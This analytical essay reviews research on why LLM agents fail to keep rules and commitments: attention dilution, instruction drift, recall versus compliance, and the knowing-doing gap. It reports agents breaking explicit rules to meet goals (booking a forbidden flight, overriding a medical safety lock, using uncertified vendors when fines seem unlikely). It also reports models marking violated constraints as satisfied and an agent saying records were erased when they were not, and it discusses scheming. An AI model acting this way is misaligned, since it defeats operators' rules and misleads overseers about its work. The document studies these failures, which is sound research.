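Ash had no function for muting a conversation or ignoring incoming messages. Shapira and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly calibrated agent would have failed without one. Elsewhere, they group the case with language models' difficulty in abstaining from an answer, which would be a fault in the model. The setup is consistent with both explanations. Ash could run commands on its machine and edit its own instruction files, which OpenClaw inserted into the context on every turn. It might have disconnected itself from Discord or written itself a standing note to stay silent, though either would have been clumsy. Repeating the conversation with a mute function would show how much of the failure came from the scaffold, but given the unanchored promises,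 Ash might not have used the function.

Ash also promised to forget the researchers' names after Alex demanded that it delete them from its memory. It removed them from its files and said the record was gone, but the current conversation was still in its context, and another researcher soon caught it acknowledging that it knew Alex. An agent with file access can erase a note, but it may have no tool for erasing what it has just read, so it can fail to keep a promise to forget just as it can fail to keep a promise to remember.

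Calling the right tool doesn't guarantee that the action will happen. OpenClaw had a scheduler, but scheduled tasks often failed to run during the study. Tang and colleagues check only that the agent called a suitable tool, so they would count a promise as anchored even if the scheduler then failed to run the task.

### How a rule can lose influence inside the context

A rule can also lose influence while every word of it remains in the context. Attention offers one possible explanation. When the network processes the current token, each of its attention heads, the many small units that compute attention weights in parallel, gives every token j in the context a score s_j. The score measures how well a vector computed from the current token matches a vector computed from token j. A function called softmax turns the N scores into the weights:

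a_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + ... + exp(s_N))

Because the function is exponential, a token that scores 3 points above another receives e³, or about 20, times its weight.

A toy calculation shows what this can do to a rule. The numbers are invented for illustration and describe no real model. Suppose that a rule takes up 50 tokens and each of them scores 3 points above every other token. In a context of 2,639 tokens, the rule receives

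50 × 20.1 / (50 × 20.1 + 2,589) = 0.28

or 28 percent of the attention. If the context grows to 12,623 tokens, the same calculation gives 7 percent, although neither the rule nor its scores have changed. The last column of the table gives the score advantage that would keep the rule at 28 percent.

| Tokens in context | Rule's share at an advantage of 3 | Advantage needed for 28 percent |
|---|---|---|
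| 2,639 | 28% | 3.0 |
| 12,623 | 7% | 4.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 9.0 |

If the rule's score advantage has a fixed upper limit, the network's design forces its share of attention toward zero as the context grows. However, the advantage needed to prevent this decline grows only with the logarithm of the context length, and training can change the scores. Repeating the rule would also help. Five copies in the context of 12,623 tokens would bring its share back to about 28 percent.

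A rule's share of attention is also an imperfect measure of how much it controls the output. A model has many attention heads across many layers, and a rule that gets little weight in one head may get plenty in another. A head's output depends on the information at each token as well as the token's weight, so a lightly weighted token can still have a large effect. The model may also have copied the rule's content into its representations of later tokens, which it can then use instead of the original words. And a head that gives high weight to "never use bullet points" may pick up the topic of bullet points without making them any less likely.

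The idea that fading attention causes agents to drift comes largely from work on models that are now old. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other under different instructions, such as always replying in French. Within eight rounds, the copy they were testing had drifted noticeably from its own instruction and begun to adopt its partner's. They then measured attention in the smaller LLaMA2-7B and showed that one attention head gave less weight to the instructions as the conversation went on.

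The instruction's share of attention stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply when the other speaker's text arrived, whereas the simple dilution in the toy calculation would have lowered it with every token. Li and colleagues noted that they had observed attention and obedience falling together, which doesn't show that one caused the other. They then raised the instruction's share π to π^k during generation, with k between 0 and 1, so that at k = 0.5 a share of 7 percent would become about 26 percent. The model followed its instructions better but scored lower on a test of general knowledge. More attention to an instruction can therefore help a model follow it, but this doesn't show that a lack of attention caused the original drift.

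### Prohibitions that fade while a requirement holds

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested how a growing context affects 12 more recent models in 4,416 trials. Each agent investigated a simulated server fault. In its second turn, it read a policy file with three requirements and five prohibitions. It had to begin every response with a status label, include an incident number, and end with an audit mark. It could not use bullet points, headings, code blocks, the first person or the word "however". At a turn between the 5th and the 25th, the user asked for a detailed incident report, and a program checked it against all eight rules.

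The trials had three versions, or arms. In the first, the agent had only three basic tools. In the second, it also received descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, which raised the average context at turn 5 from 2,639 to 12,623 tokens, the two lengths used in the toy calculation. The third replaced the cloud-computing descriptions with 20 neutral ones of about the same length, to separate the effect of length from the effect of content.

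In the best-known result, Mistral Large 3, given only the basic tools, obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73 percent of reports at turn 5 but only 33 percent at turn 16. It included the required incident number every time. Gamage concludes that agents gradually stop obeying prohibitions but keep meeting requirements. An operator who monitors only required labels would miss the violations.

| Mistral Large 3, compliance at turn (%) | 5 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 20 | 25 |
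|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bullet points, basic tools | 73 | 53 | 37 | 33 | 27 | 20 |
| No bullet points, 20 extra tools | 50 | 53 | 37 | 43 | 33 | 20 |
| Incident number, either arm | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The decline in Mistral is large and hard to attribute to chance. Gamage's explanation, that accumulating text dilutes attention to the policy, fits the data less well. The extra tools added roughly 10,000 tokens but lowered compliance only at turn 5. From turn 10 on, the agents with the longer context complied as often as the others or slightly more often. Each figure rests on only 30 trials, so the small differences mean little, but if longer context simply reduced compliance, the second row should have stayed below the first.

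The content of the added text also mattered more than its length in the padding test. Gamage ran this test on only two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and recorded only whether each report broke any rule. The cloud tools raised the failure rate in both. Neutral descriptions, though somewhat longer than the real ones, reproduced 38 percent of the increase in Gemini and none of it in Llama. Attention could still be responsible, because text about cloud operations is relevant to a server fault and may earn higher attention scores than padding. In that case, the kind of text competing with the rule would matter more than the number of tokens. A regression across the trials found that failures rose with the number of tokens, which is hard to reconcile with the padding test. None of the models in which bullet points became more common received the padding, so the cause of their decline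 remains open.

Prohibitions and requirements don't differ as cleanly as the paper's title suggests. Mistral obeyed the bans on "however" and the first person almost perfectly at every depth, and its compliance fell steeply only for the bans on bullet points and code blocks. Qwen 3.5 met the requirement for a closing audit mark in fewer than half of its reports at every depth. Gamage tried to rule out difficulty as an explanation by comparing the ban on bullet points with the requirement to include the incident number, both of which he rated hard. But copying a fixed number seems much easier than writing a long technical report without bullets.

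The incident number may also have held up so well because it appeared in every earlier response, giving the model a growing set of examples to copy. Avoiding bullet points leaves no such visible example, and a single slip puts a bulleted list into the context. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't separate this effect from fading attention.

He chose formatting rules because a program can check them and because safety training doesn't already enforce them. He thinks they have the same structure as "never reveal a password", which also tells a model to suppress something it might otherwise write. No one has tested whether the password rule would fade at the same rate. Training may reinforce it in a way that it doesn't reinforce a ban on bullet points, but an agent could also face more pressure to break it.

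Gemma 4 31B barely declined. In 363 trials, it used forbidden bullet points twice and broke no other rule. Gamage suggests that the cause may be its training, its version of attention, or its hosting service, which might quietly reinsert the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context). The hosting explanation is unlikely because the rules were in a file that the agent read in its second turn, not in the system prompt. All these models are transformers, a kind of network based on attention, but a long context doesn't make every transformer forget such rules.

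### Reminders and rules that come due later

Gamage recommends repeating the rules before compliance falls below 50 percent, which would mean every ten turns for Mistral and every seven for Qwen. He writes that reminders restore compliance, but none of the three arms included one. The interval for Qwen also comes from trials with only the basic tools. With the 20 extra tools, Qwen already broke the bullet-point rule in 90 percent of reports at turn 5, so a reminder at turn 7 would come too late.

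*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) tested reminders, though in single responses rather than long sessions. The study borrows from psychology the idea of prospective memory, which is remembering to do something at the right moment later, such as posting a letter on the way home. People do this less reliably when busy with another task. Mittal gave three models a writing task with a formatting rule, then added other work, such as questions or arithmetic problems. The models followed the rule 86 to 89 percent of the time without the extra work, and 67 to 72 percent of the time with five arithmetic problems.

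Compliance fell most for rules about the end of the response. When Mittal added a single arithmetic problem, DeepSeek-V3.1's compliance with an instruction to end on a set phrase fell by 50 percentage points. Compliance with bans on particular words hardly fell at all. Mittal's explanation is that a ban applies at every token, so the model has to keep enforcing it, while a closing phrase is needed only once, after hundreds of tokens about something else. Each kind of rule had only six test items, so the size of any one drop is uncertain.

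This is nearly the reverse of Gamage's pattern, in which the prohibitions were the weaker rules. But both studies found trouble with text required at the end of a response, including Qwen's audit mark. Whether a rule requires or forbids something seems to matter less than when it applies and what it competes with. For example, a request for a detailed technical report invites bulleted lists but gives a model little reason to write "however". Habit can't be the whole explanation, because using commas is deeply habitual in English, yet two of Mittal's three models lost no compliance with a ban on them. The models may also have practised such rules in training, since the rules come from a public test released in 2023.

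With a reminder, compliance rose to between 90 and 100 percent under every kind of extra work. The reminder prompt stated the rule under a heading in capitals and ended by telling the model to follow all the formatting instructions. But it also left out the original writing task, so the model had less to do. This may partly explain why compliance was usually higher than in the baseline with no extra work. The result is encouraging for developers who want a simple fix, but researchers who use reminders to diagnose a failure can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from the reminder itself.

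Keeping to the format can also reduce accuracy on the task. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 93 percent of single arithmetic problems without a formatting rule, but scored 27 percent on sets of three with a rule and a reminder. Part of that gap comes from comparing one problem with three, but the number of problems alone can't explain it, because the model scored 54 percent on sets of five.

### Competing cues

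The Stroop task tests how well people follow an instruction when something in front of them suggests a different response. A person sees the word "red" printed in blue and has to name the colour of the ink. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave a written version to 54 open-weight models and compared their results with published human data. A text label replaced the ink, and the model had to report the label and ignore the word.

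When the word and the label matched, the models were right 93 percent of the time and people 98 percent. When the two conflicted, accuracy fell to 56 percent for the models but only to 93 percent for people. In most of their errors on the conflicting trials, the models followed the wrong cue and gave the word itself. The text was short and contained the right answer, and the models had no time limit, so neither time pressure nor trouble recalling something from far back in a long context can explain the result.

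Earlier material can also interfere with more recent material, as when an old telephone number comes to mind in place of the new one. Psychologists call this proactive interference. A related confusion occurs in the n-back task, in which a person or model reads a series of letters and has to say whether the current one matches the letter two places back. Some letters are lures, which match a nearby letter but not the one two places back. People said "match" to true matches 37 percentage points more often than to lures. For the models the difference was only 5 points, although all the earlier letters remained visible.

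The models also labelled 33 percent of the letters that were neither matches nor lures as matches, compared with 7 percent for people. Some models may have misunderstood the task. We can't tell from their answers whether a model consulted the wrong letter or found the right one and misread it among its neighbours. The difference would matter for an agent with a rule in its context, because marking the rule more clearly might help a model that can't find it but would do less for one that finds it and misreads it because of nearby text.

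In digit span, a test of repeating numbers, the models could see all the digits and reproduced lists of nine much better than people did from memory. But when they had to reverse just three digits, which they could still see, they were right only 61 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for people.

On two tests of control, the models weren't clearly worse than people. The flanker task asks for the direction of an arrow surrounded by arrows pointing the other way. The conflicting arrows caused more errors in models than in people, but the gap was small enough that it could be due to chance. Another task required withholding a response to certain colours. The models responded wrongly 25 percent of the time and people 21 percent, which could also be due to chance. A general inability to suppress responses should have shown up in that task too.

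### Network design or learned control

Patel, Wang and Fan attribute the weakness to the network itself. They describe transformer attention as deficient in executive control, the capacity to select goal-relevant information when other information competes with it. The Stroop results give this view some support. In Hou and colleagues' data, the gap between models and people appeared in all 23 model families, and across the tasks as a whole larger models weren't consistently closer to human behaviour. A flaw in the shared design would produce this pattern. But the models also share a training method, which is to predict ordinary writing. In ordinary writing a colour word nearly always matters for its meaning, so this training reinforces the habit of attending to meaning, which the Stroop task penalises.

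The n-back results favour learned control. Three of the 54 models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and only those three separated true matches from lures better than people do. None of the three had more than 14 billion parameters, while the largest model tested had 141 billion. All three are transformers, so a transformer can pick out the right letter. Reasoning gives a model extra steps to list and compare the letters, and these models learned to use those steps in training. An agent might be able to check a rule in much the same way before it acts.

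Gamage's results also point mainly to learned control, because Gemma kept nearly every rule under the same conditions in which Mistral kept fewer and fewer. The two models differ in architecture as well as training, so the cause could still be something specific to Mistral's design, but not a limit common to all transformers. The empty commitments also reflect both a structural limit and differences between models. No model can send a reminder without a scheduler, but GPT-6.1 Sol usually said so and the smaller models often didn't.

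Softmax is the strongest candidate for a limit built into the network design, because a rule whose score advantage can't keep growing must lose its share of attention in a long enough context. But none of these experiments shows that current agents break rules for this reason. Gamage's trials never went much beyond 35,000 tokens, and by the toy calculation, a score advantage of about 5.6 would have been enough to keep 28 percent of attention on the rule.

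Shapira and colleagues identify another limit that may be inherent in the design. A language model receives its owner's rules, a stranger's message and the contents of a web page as tokens in the same context, and nothing in the tokens guarantees who wrote them. Training can teach a model to give more weight to text marked as a rule, and a scaffold can add the marks and check who sent a message. But the model still has to tell rules from other text by reading, so it may give a convincing imitation of a rule as much weight as the real one.

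## Rules that are remembered but not applied

An agent that breaks a rule can often recite it when asked, but the log of its actions rarely shows that it remembers the rule. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label what went wrong in failed agent runs. They found that planning errors and memory failures, including forgotten constraints, became the main types of failure as tasks grew longer. But the log can look the same whether the agent forgot a constraint or remembered it and ignored it. To find out which happened, someone has to ask the agent to state the rule around the time of the violation, without reminding it of the rule.

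### One dialogue, two branches

Zhu and Yuan test whether a model remembers a rule and whether it follows the rule in separate copies of the same dialogue. Each dialogue begins with one lasting rule, for example that every answer must be a numbered list of exactly three items. Several turns on related subjects follow without repeating the rule, and some encourage the model to break it, for instance by asking for the pros and cons of every option. At turn 3, 5, 7, 10 or 12, the dialogue splits into two branches. In one, the user asks the next question and a judge checks whether the answer follows the rule. In the other, the user asks the model to list all current instructions. Neither branch contains the other's question, so reciting the rule can't improve the answer.

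Let r be 1 if the model states the rule correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let b be 1 if its answer keeps the rule and 0 if it doesn't. Two kinds of mismatch are possible:

- Behavioural drift (r = 1, b = 0): the model states the rule but breaks it.
- Declarative fade (r = 0, b = 1): the model keeps the rule but doesn't state it.

Zhu and Yuan count mismatches between recall and compliance one dialogue at a time, because averages can hide them. If 10 dialogues in 100 showed drift and another 10 showed fade, the two overall rates would be identical.

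They ran 125 tests on each of seven models and repeated the recall question for every answer that failed.

| Model | Answers that passed (%) | Failures | Failures with the rule recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 100.0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.4 | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 96.0 | 5 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 95.2 | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.4 | 7 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.4 | 12 | 10 |
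| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.4 | 47 | 43 |

In 70 of the 79 failures (88.6 percent), the model could still state the rule. Gemini accounts for more than half of the failures, but the share is still 84.4 percent without it. The average pass rate also barely changed, from 90.9 percent at turn 3 to 90.0 percent at turn 12. If models were forgetting the rule, the rate should have dropped as the conversation got longer.

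The 88.6 percent figure probably overestimates how often models break rules they remember. An answer passed only if it completed the user's request and followed the rule, so a model could follow the rule and still fail by answering badly. Zhu and Yuan scored the two separately in a smaller check of 70 answers. Thirty answers failed, but only 13 of those broke the rule. If the failures in the main test were similarly mixed, many of the main test's 70 cases were ordinary mistakes by models that followed the rule.

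The smaller check also reversed the main finding, since the models recalled the rule in only 3 of the 13 violations. The other 10 came from Claude and Gemini, which together stated the rule correctly in just 1 of 20 recall tests. Forgetting alone doesn't seem to explain this, because Claude followed the rule in 6 of its 10 answers. In one of these cases, it ended its answer with a word count in brackets, as the rule required, but refused to state the rule in the other branch. The test can't distinguish a model that won't disclose its instructions from one that has lost them, so correct recall is stronger evidence that a model remembers a rule than failed recall is that it has forgotten it.

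Longer dialogues show drift more clearly. Zhu and Yuan tested the six models other than Gemini at up to 50 turns. At turn 50, the models recalled every numerical rule but complied with only 79.2 percent of them. All five failures involved rules that required the model to count something in its own answer. The models seem to have lost count, which is an inability, and nothing in the five cases suggests that they preferred to break the rules.

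### Putting the rule back in front of the model

Zhu and Yuan also tried to fix the failures with Structured State Anchoring, a method that inserts a list of the active rules at every turn, rewords each rule as a condition that a program or model can check, and then checks the answer, allowing up to two retries. At turn 12, it raised Gemini's pass rate from 54.0 to 78.4 percent, Claude's from 88.0 to 96.0 percent, and GPT-5.4's from 96.0 to 99.2 percent. A plain reminder raised Gemini's to only 65.6 percent. They attribute 62 percent of the recovery to the inserted list, 14 percent to the rewording, and 24 percent to the checks and retries.

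A list of rules helped models that could mostly recite them already. Being able to recite a rule on request evidently doesn't guarantee that the rule is prominent enough to shape an answer about something else. This favours poor learned control as the explanation. But a reminder can also change how important the rule seems. The plain version included an instruction to apply the rule "without exception", and a model that had been weighing the rule against a fuller answer might then weigh it differently.

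The repair can cause errors when rules change. In 35 dialogues where the user had withdrawn or changed a rule, the models wrongly followed the old rule once. They did so 26 times (74.3 percent) when Zhu and Yuan inserted an outdated list, and never when the list was updated. An agent that obeys whatever the list contains is easier to control, but its commitments depend on how well the software maintains the list.

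### Asking for something better

The distracting turns in this test were mild. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) used a similar split to study users who keep asking for more. Seven models wrote research proposals from briefs with five to eight hard constraints each, such as limits on resources. The user then either said only "Continue" or asked the model to make the proposal more novel, strengthen the design or add another component. Adherence to the constraints was about 0.33 points lower on a 0-to-4 scale after the demanding turns than after the same number of neutral ones. This suggests that the content of the requests mattered as well as the length of the conversation.

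The models could restate their constraints almost perfectly throughout. Kruthof counts a run as "knows but violates" if the model restates the constraints but its proposal stretches or breaks at least one. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, the rate under pressure ranged from 7.9 percent for GPT-5.4 to 93.4 percent for Llama-3.3-70B. With GPT-5.4 as judge, it ranged from 42.1 to 98.7 percent. The rate depends on how strict the judge is, and most of the lapses Opus found stretched a constraint rather than broke it. Human raters found outright violations in 7.7 percent of the proposals written in a single turn and 36.6 percent of those written under pressure, so the automatic judges don't account for all of the effect.

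A request for more novelty may give the model a goal that competes with staying within the budget, but it also makes the budget harder to keep to. Proposals written under pressure had 14.6 methodological parts on average, compared with 9.7 for those written in one turn, and the model has to check each part against the constraints. Pressure can therefore reveal both weak control and a competing motive.

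The models' own checklists also leave it unclear whether they noticed the violations. Kruthof prompted the models for a final list of constraints, and in 229 cases that list included a constraint the proposal had stretched or broken. The models marked 223 of these as satisfied and flagged none. They may have missed the violations, or noticed them and preferred to look compliant. Restating the brief partway through cut the violation rate from 55.4 to 36.0 percent for Qwen3-235B but left Llama's almost unchanged, at 92.1 percent.

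### The Akrasia Benchmark

Yang (2025), in *The Seeds of Scheming*, proposes that such failures are akrasia, or weakness of will. The Akrasia Benchmark is a first attempt to measure it. It has 132 questions, drawn from general facts, arithmetic and common misconceptions, and puts each of them to a model in four conditions:

- Baseline: a plain question, such as what the capital of France is.
- Synonym: the same question in different words.
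- Temporal: the same question after about 250 tokens of filler.
- Temptation: the question with a push towards a wrong answer. The push may be a claim that many people say London, a misleading multiple-choice option, or a leading question such as "It's not Paris, is it?"

Yang treats a correct baseline answer as the model's commitment and counts how often the model repeats it. The synonym and temporal conditions control for random inconsistency and distraction.

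| Share of correct answers repeated | Reworded | After filler | Under temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.99–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.83–0.88 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94–0.96 |

The ranges cover four ways of sampling the models' answers. The drop under temptation is clear for Llama and small for Qwen. All three models are small and old, and Yang describes the method as preliminary and much too simple. In a comparison of models from 1 to 405 billion parameters, larger models were better at resisting the claims about what other people say, but they didn't clearly improve on the misleading options and did slightly worse on the leading questions. If the benchmark measured a single capacity for self-control, resistance to all three kinds of temptation should have changed in the same direction as model size increased.

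Yielding on a fact is probably not weakness of will. The model has made no resolution, and it isn't choosing between actions it has ranked. If the claim about London persuades it, it has changed its mind, however foolishly. If it misreads "It's not Paris, is it?", it has made a mistake about language. The case comes closest to akrasia if the model still takes Paris to be the capital and says London to agree with the user. Zhu and Yuan's method could check this. A researcher would copy the conversation at the point where the model answers London, then use the copy to ask a neutral question about French geography whose answer depends on which city is the capital. If the model relies on Paris there, it gave the user an answer it didn't accept.

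Yang also asked 11 models whether scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a goal, was the best course of action. All answered no, though several had behaved in ways that looked like scheming in tests by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research. Yang takes this contrast as a strong sign of akrasia. But rejecting scheming in general doesn't show that a model recognised its behaviour in a particular test as scheming, or that it judged the behaviour wrong at the time.

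### Right reasoning, greedy action

The knowing-doing gap is a model's failure to act on what it knows about a task. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates it most clearly. Google's Gemma2 models were given a row of buttons, each of which gave random rewards around its own unknown average. A player with 50 presses has to divide them between trying new buttons and using the best one found so far.

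A standard algorithm called UCB, for upper confidence bound, solves this by giving each button a score. In its usual form, the score of button i at turn t is

score_i = average reward of i + √(2 ln t / n_i)

where n_i is the number of times the player has pressed it. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. At turn 20, a button that has averaged 0.5 over 15 presses scores 1.13, and a button that has averaged 0.3 over 5 presses scores 1.39, so the player should press the second. An untried button has an unlimited bonus and comes first.

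Schmied and colleagues told the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, to write out the algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. It correctly calculated which button to press 87 percent of the time. After a correct calculation, it pressed the right button in 21 percent of cases and a "greedy" one, meaning the button with the highest score among those already tried, in 58 percent (the paper's introduction gives 64). By this definition, the right choice and the greedy one differ only when an untried button has the highest score, so the model typically failed by calculating that it should press an untried button and then pressing one it had already tried.

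The behaviour called *greedy* may owe as much to habit as to motive. When the history repeated one button many times, the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, copied the pattern, pressing that button up to 96 percent of the time even if it paid badly. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14 percent of the time and favoured buttons that had paid well. When the setup tried every button once at the start, the largest model came close to UCB's performance. It could choose well among buttons already tried and went wrong mainly when it had to try a new one.

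Schmied and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the two smaller models on their own written reasoning, rewarding the reasoning and actions that earned more in the game. After 30,000 updates, the smallest model tried 12 percent more of the buttons, and both models came closer to the best possible earnings. Awarding an extra point for each untried button raised the share of buttons tried from 50 to 70 percent. The researchers say in their abstract that training narrowed the knowing-doing gap, but these results measure exploration and earnings. They made the direct comparison of calculations with actions on the largest model, before any such training.

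The failures that training removed weren't limits of the network design. The same holds for *StateWise*, where training raised compliance with active rules by 4 to 9 percentage points at every turn. But the success of training doesn't show whether the failures came from weak control or a competing motive. Giving a model a point for each new button may teach it to value novelty, or to carry out the conclusion it has just written down.

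Other explanations of the gap are more mechanical. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) proposes that models know the right policy but can't randomize their actions in the proportions it requires. This could matter in games that reward unpredictability, but it can't explain why Gemma2 pressed the wrong button, because UCB involves no chance once the scores are known. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that write a correct algorithm and then fail to execute it. It notes that running the algorithm in an external program avoids the problem, though that doesn't reveal the cause.

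### Failures in both directions

The gap persists in much newer models. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) had four models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4, manage an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. The models had to infer hidden problems, such as a congested port, from noisy reports and explain every order in writing. They identified 84 to 88 percent of the problems, usually within a week. Yet two of the four did worse overall than a simple ordering rule that ignored the reports.

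During long disruptions, 34 to 43 percent of the weeks in which a model had correctly identified a problem still ended with the shelves empty. No single motive explains all the failures. The empty shelves suggest a reluctance to spend money, but the two models with the worst overall results ran out least often in such weeks and seem to have lost by paying too much for protection. Identifying a problem is also only part of knowing how to respond, since a manager can see that the port is congested and still not know how many units to order.

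*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested models on cancer cases. In 3.1 to 9.1 percent of the cases, a model's reasoning mentioned the correct next step but its final decision left it out. This gap between reasoning and decision was widest in the most cautious models, which suggests a disposition to defer. But a model may have mentioned the step only as one of several options, without judging it best.

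*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the failures in which a competing motive is hardest to see. An agent running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. In three cases that the paper describes, the agent correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into the wall anyway, with nothing to gain by doing so.

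Okcu and colleagues also tried to measure the gap across 3,194 moves. They estimated the agent's beliefs from its internal activity, and used its choices to estimate how much it valued each position. The gap is the difference in expected value, given those beliefs, between the best move and the move the agent made. It fell from 0.467 before the agent reasoned to 0.268 afterwards, although the estimated beliefs became less certain. Reasoning seems to have helped the agent use what it knew, not only improve its beliefs. The measure is rough, because the estimated values predicted only 45 percent of the agent's moves in new positions, even after reasoning. Also, a network doesn't necessarily use the information that researchers can extract from it.

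### What intact recall leaves open

A model that states a rule correctly but breaks it still remembers the rule, but this alone doesn't show whether it failed to apply the rule or gave priority to something else. The models that lost count of their own words could still recall the rule and had no visible reason to break it. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, 96 percent of the violations came with reasoning that mentioned the rule, and a competing motive is much easier to see in that study.

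The agents in that study bought office supplies under a rule that required certified vendors. The cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. Gemini 3 Flash always complied when the prompt gave a plain command and didn't mention a penalty. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell to 34 percent. When the audit was likely and the fine was $7,200, compliance returned to 100 percent. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, but the differences are far too large to be noise.

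The model was able to apply the rule, since it did so in two of the three conditions. The larger fine cannot have worked merely by drawing attention to the rule, because the smaller fine also drew attention to it and had the opposite effect. Compliance depended on the cost of breaking the rule, as it would if the model were weighing the rule against the savings.

In the recall tests, Zhu and Yuan varied the distance from the rule and its prominence, but not what the model stood to gain by breaking it. If the failures came from a competing motive, they should become rarer when the model gains nothing by breaking the rule and more common when it gains a lot, even if the task stays equally difficult. If they came from weak control, changing the stakes should have little effect, but a tool that checks the answer should help. For example, a word counter would probably help a model that loses count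 at 50 turns more than a larger fine would.

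## Giving up a rule to finish the task

Jiang and Tang looked for a competing motive by giving agents tasks that they could finish only by breaking a rule. One agent had to get its user to Tokyo by nine but was forbidden to book a flight. It obeyed at first, checking rail routes until it was sure that none would arrive on time. Then it wrote that "the strict policy leads to failure" and booked a flight. When the trip wasn't urgent, the agent refused at the same dead end, so it probably still had the rule in mind but gave the deadline more weight.

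One pair of runs can't settle the question, because urgency may also change how the agent interprets the rule. If the person pleading about the deadline also banned flights, an agent might guess that the ban no longer applies. That reading would be presumptuous, and an instruction to ask before making exceptions might fix it.

Jiang and Tang's medical example raises a different problem, because they have no category for a justified exception. In the mild version, a parent asks for antibiotics for a child with a fever and a sore throat, and the agent sends them to a doctor. In the severe version, a patient is cut off from help and getting worse, and the agent overrides a safety lock, reasoning that saving a life matters more than an administrative rule. Many people would want the agent to do this, but Jiang and Tang count the override as a rationalization.

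### Adherence and success

The full experiment used 1,000 tasks, adapted from public tests of travel planning, web browsing and tool use or written for the medical setting. Each task had a version with low pressure and a version with high pressure. Jiang and Tang measured adherence as

adherence = (1/T) × (c_1 + c_2 + ... + c_T)

where T is the number of steps and c_t is the share of the applicable constraints that the agent satisfied at step t. They measured success separately, as the share of tasks in which the agent reached the goal, even by breaking a rule, or correctly explained why an impossible task couldn't be done.

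| | Adherence, low → high pressure | Success, low → high pressure | Rationalization (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.426 → 0.322 | 0.131 → 0.092 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.458 → 0.328 | 0.122 → 0.116 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.431 → 0.397 | 0.481 → 0.500 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.692 → 0.468 | 0.663 → 0.585 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 → 0.545 | 0.609 → 0.690 | 4.6 |

Jiang and Tang conclude that capable agents give up rules for results. GPT-4o fits this conclusion best, since its adherence fell while its success rose, and a plot of individual runs shows many of them moving in that direction. Gemini 2.5 Pro fits much less well because its success also fell, even though it lost more adherence than any other model. It may have broken rules to try to finish the task and failed anyway, but a model that was struggling with the task would produce the same figures.

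GPT-4o's higher success rate is also ambiguous. A well-explained refusal of an impossible task counts as a success, so part of the increase could come from better refusals. The published averages don't separate refusals from goals the agent reached by breaking a rule.

Adherence was poor even without much pressure. GPT-4o failed 29 percent of the checks in the low-pressure version and 45 percent in the high-pressure version, so nearly two thirds of its failures under high pressure can't be attributed to the added pressure. In a preliminary study, Jiang and Tang also lowered compliance without urgent messages, by stretching tasks beyond fifty steps and making the tools unreliable. Compliance fell more for rules the user stated explicitly than for commonsense requirements, such as a sensible order of cities.

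The Tokyo run isn't typical of the violations that lower the averages, either. An agent that kept a single rule for 49 steps and broke it at step 50 would still score 0.98, so an average of 0.545 must come mostly from violations that began early or continued for many steps.

### Excuses and overload

Jiang and Tang also had GPT-4o read the agents' written reasoning and score it for rationalization. A score of 0 means a firm refusal, 2 means the agent broke the rule through confusion or forgetting, and 5 means it acknowledged the rule and argued that the goal justified breaking it. Qwen3-8B, the smallest model, averaged 1.6, and Jiang and Tang infer that it was overloaded and lost track of its constraints. GPT-4o and Gemini scored above 4, which they take as a sign that stronger models use their reasoning to construct excuses.

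GPT-4o was therefore scoring its own reasoning as well as other models'. As a check, three people scored 300 samples, and GPT-4o agreed with the majority 92.3 percent of the time. Its scores therefore track something people can see in the text, although the text may not reflect what produced the action.

The contrast between small and large models is harder to accept. A model could average 1.6 without being confused if it refused firmly in 68 percent of runs and rationalized fully in the other 32 percent. A small model might also put the goal first as often as a large one but write worse excuses for it.

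Models with higher scores didn't consistently lose more adherence. GPT-4o lost 23 percent of its low-pressure adherence and Qwen3-8B lost 24 percent, while Llama-3-70B, with a score of 3.5, lost only 8 percent. GPT-4o also kept more of its rules under high pressure than Qwen3-8B did under low pressure. Stronger reasoning seems to help agents keep rules, even if it also makes them better at excusing violations.

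The effect of reminders is better evidence that the models fail for different reasons. Repeating the constraints raised Qwen3-32B's adherence under high pressure from 0.328 to 0.409, while GPT-4o's fell slightly, from 0.545 to 0.511. We would expect this if Qwen3-32B had been losing track of the rules and GPT-4o had been overriding them. A cleaner test would have included Qwen3-8B, which the paper describes as overloaded.

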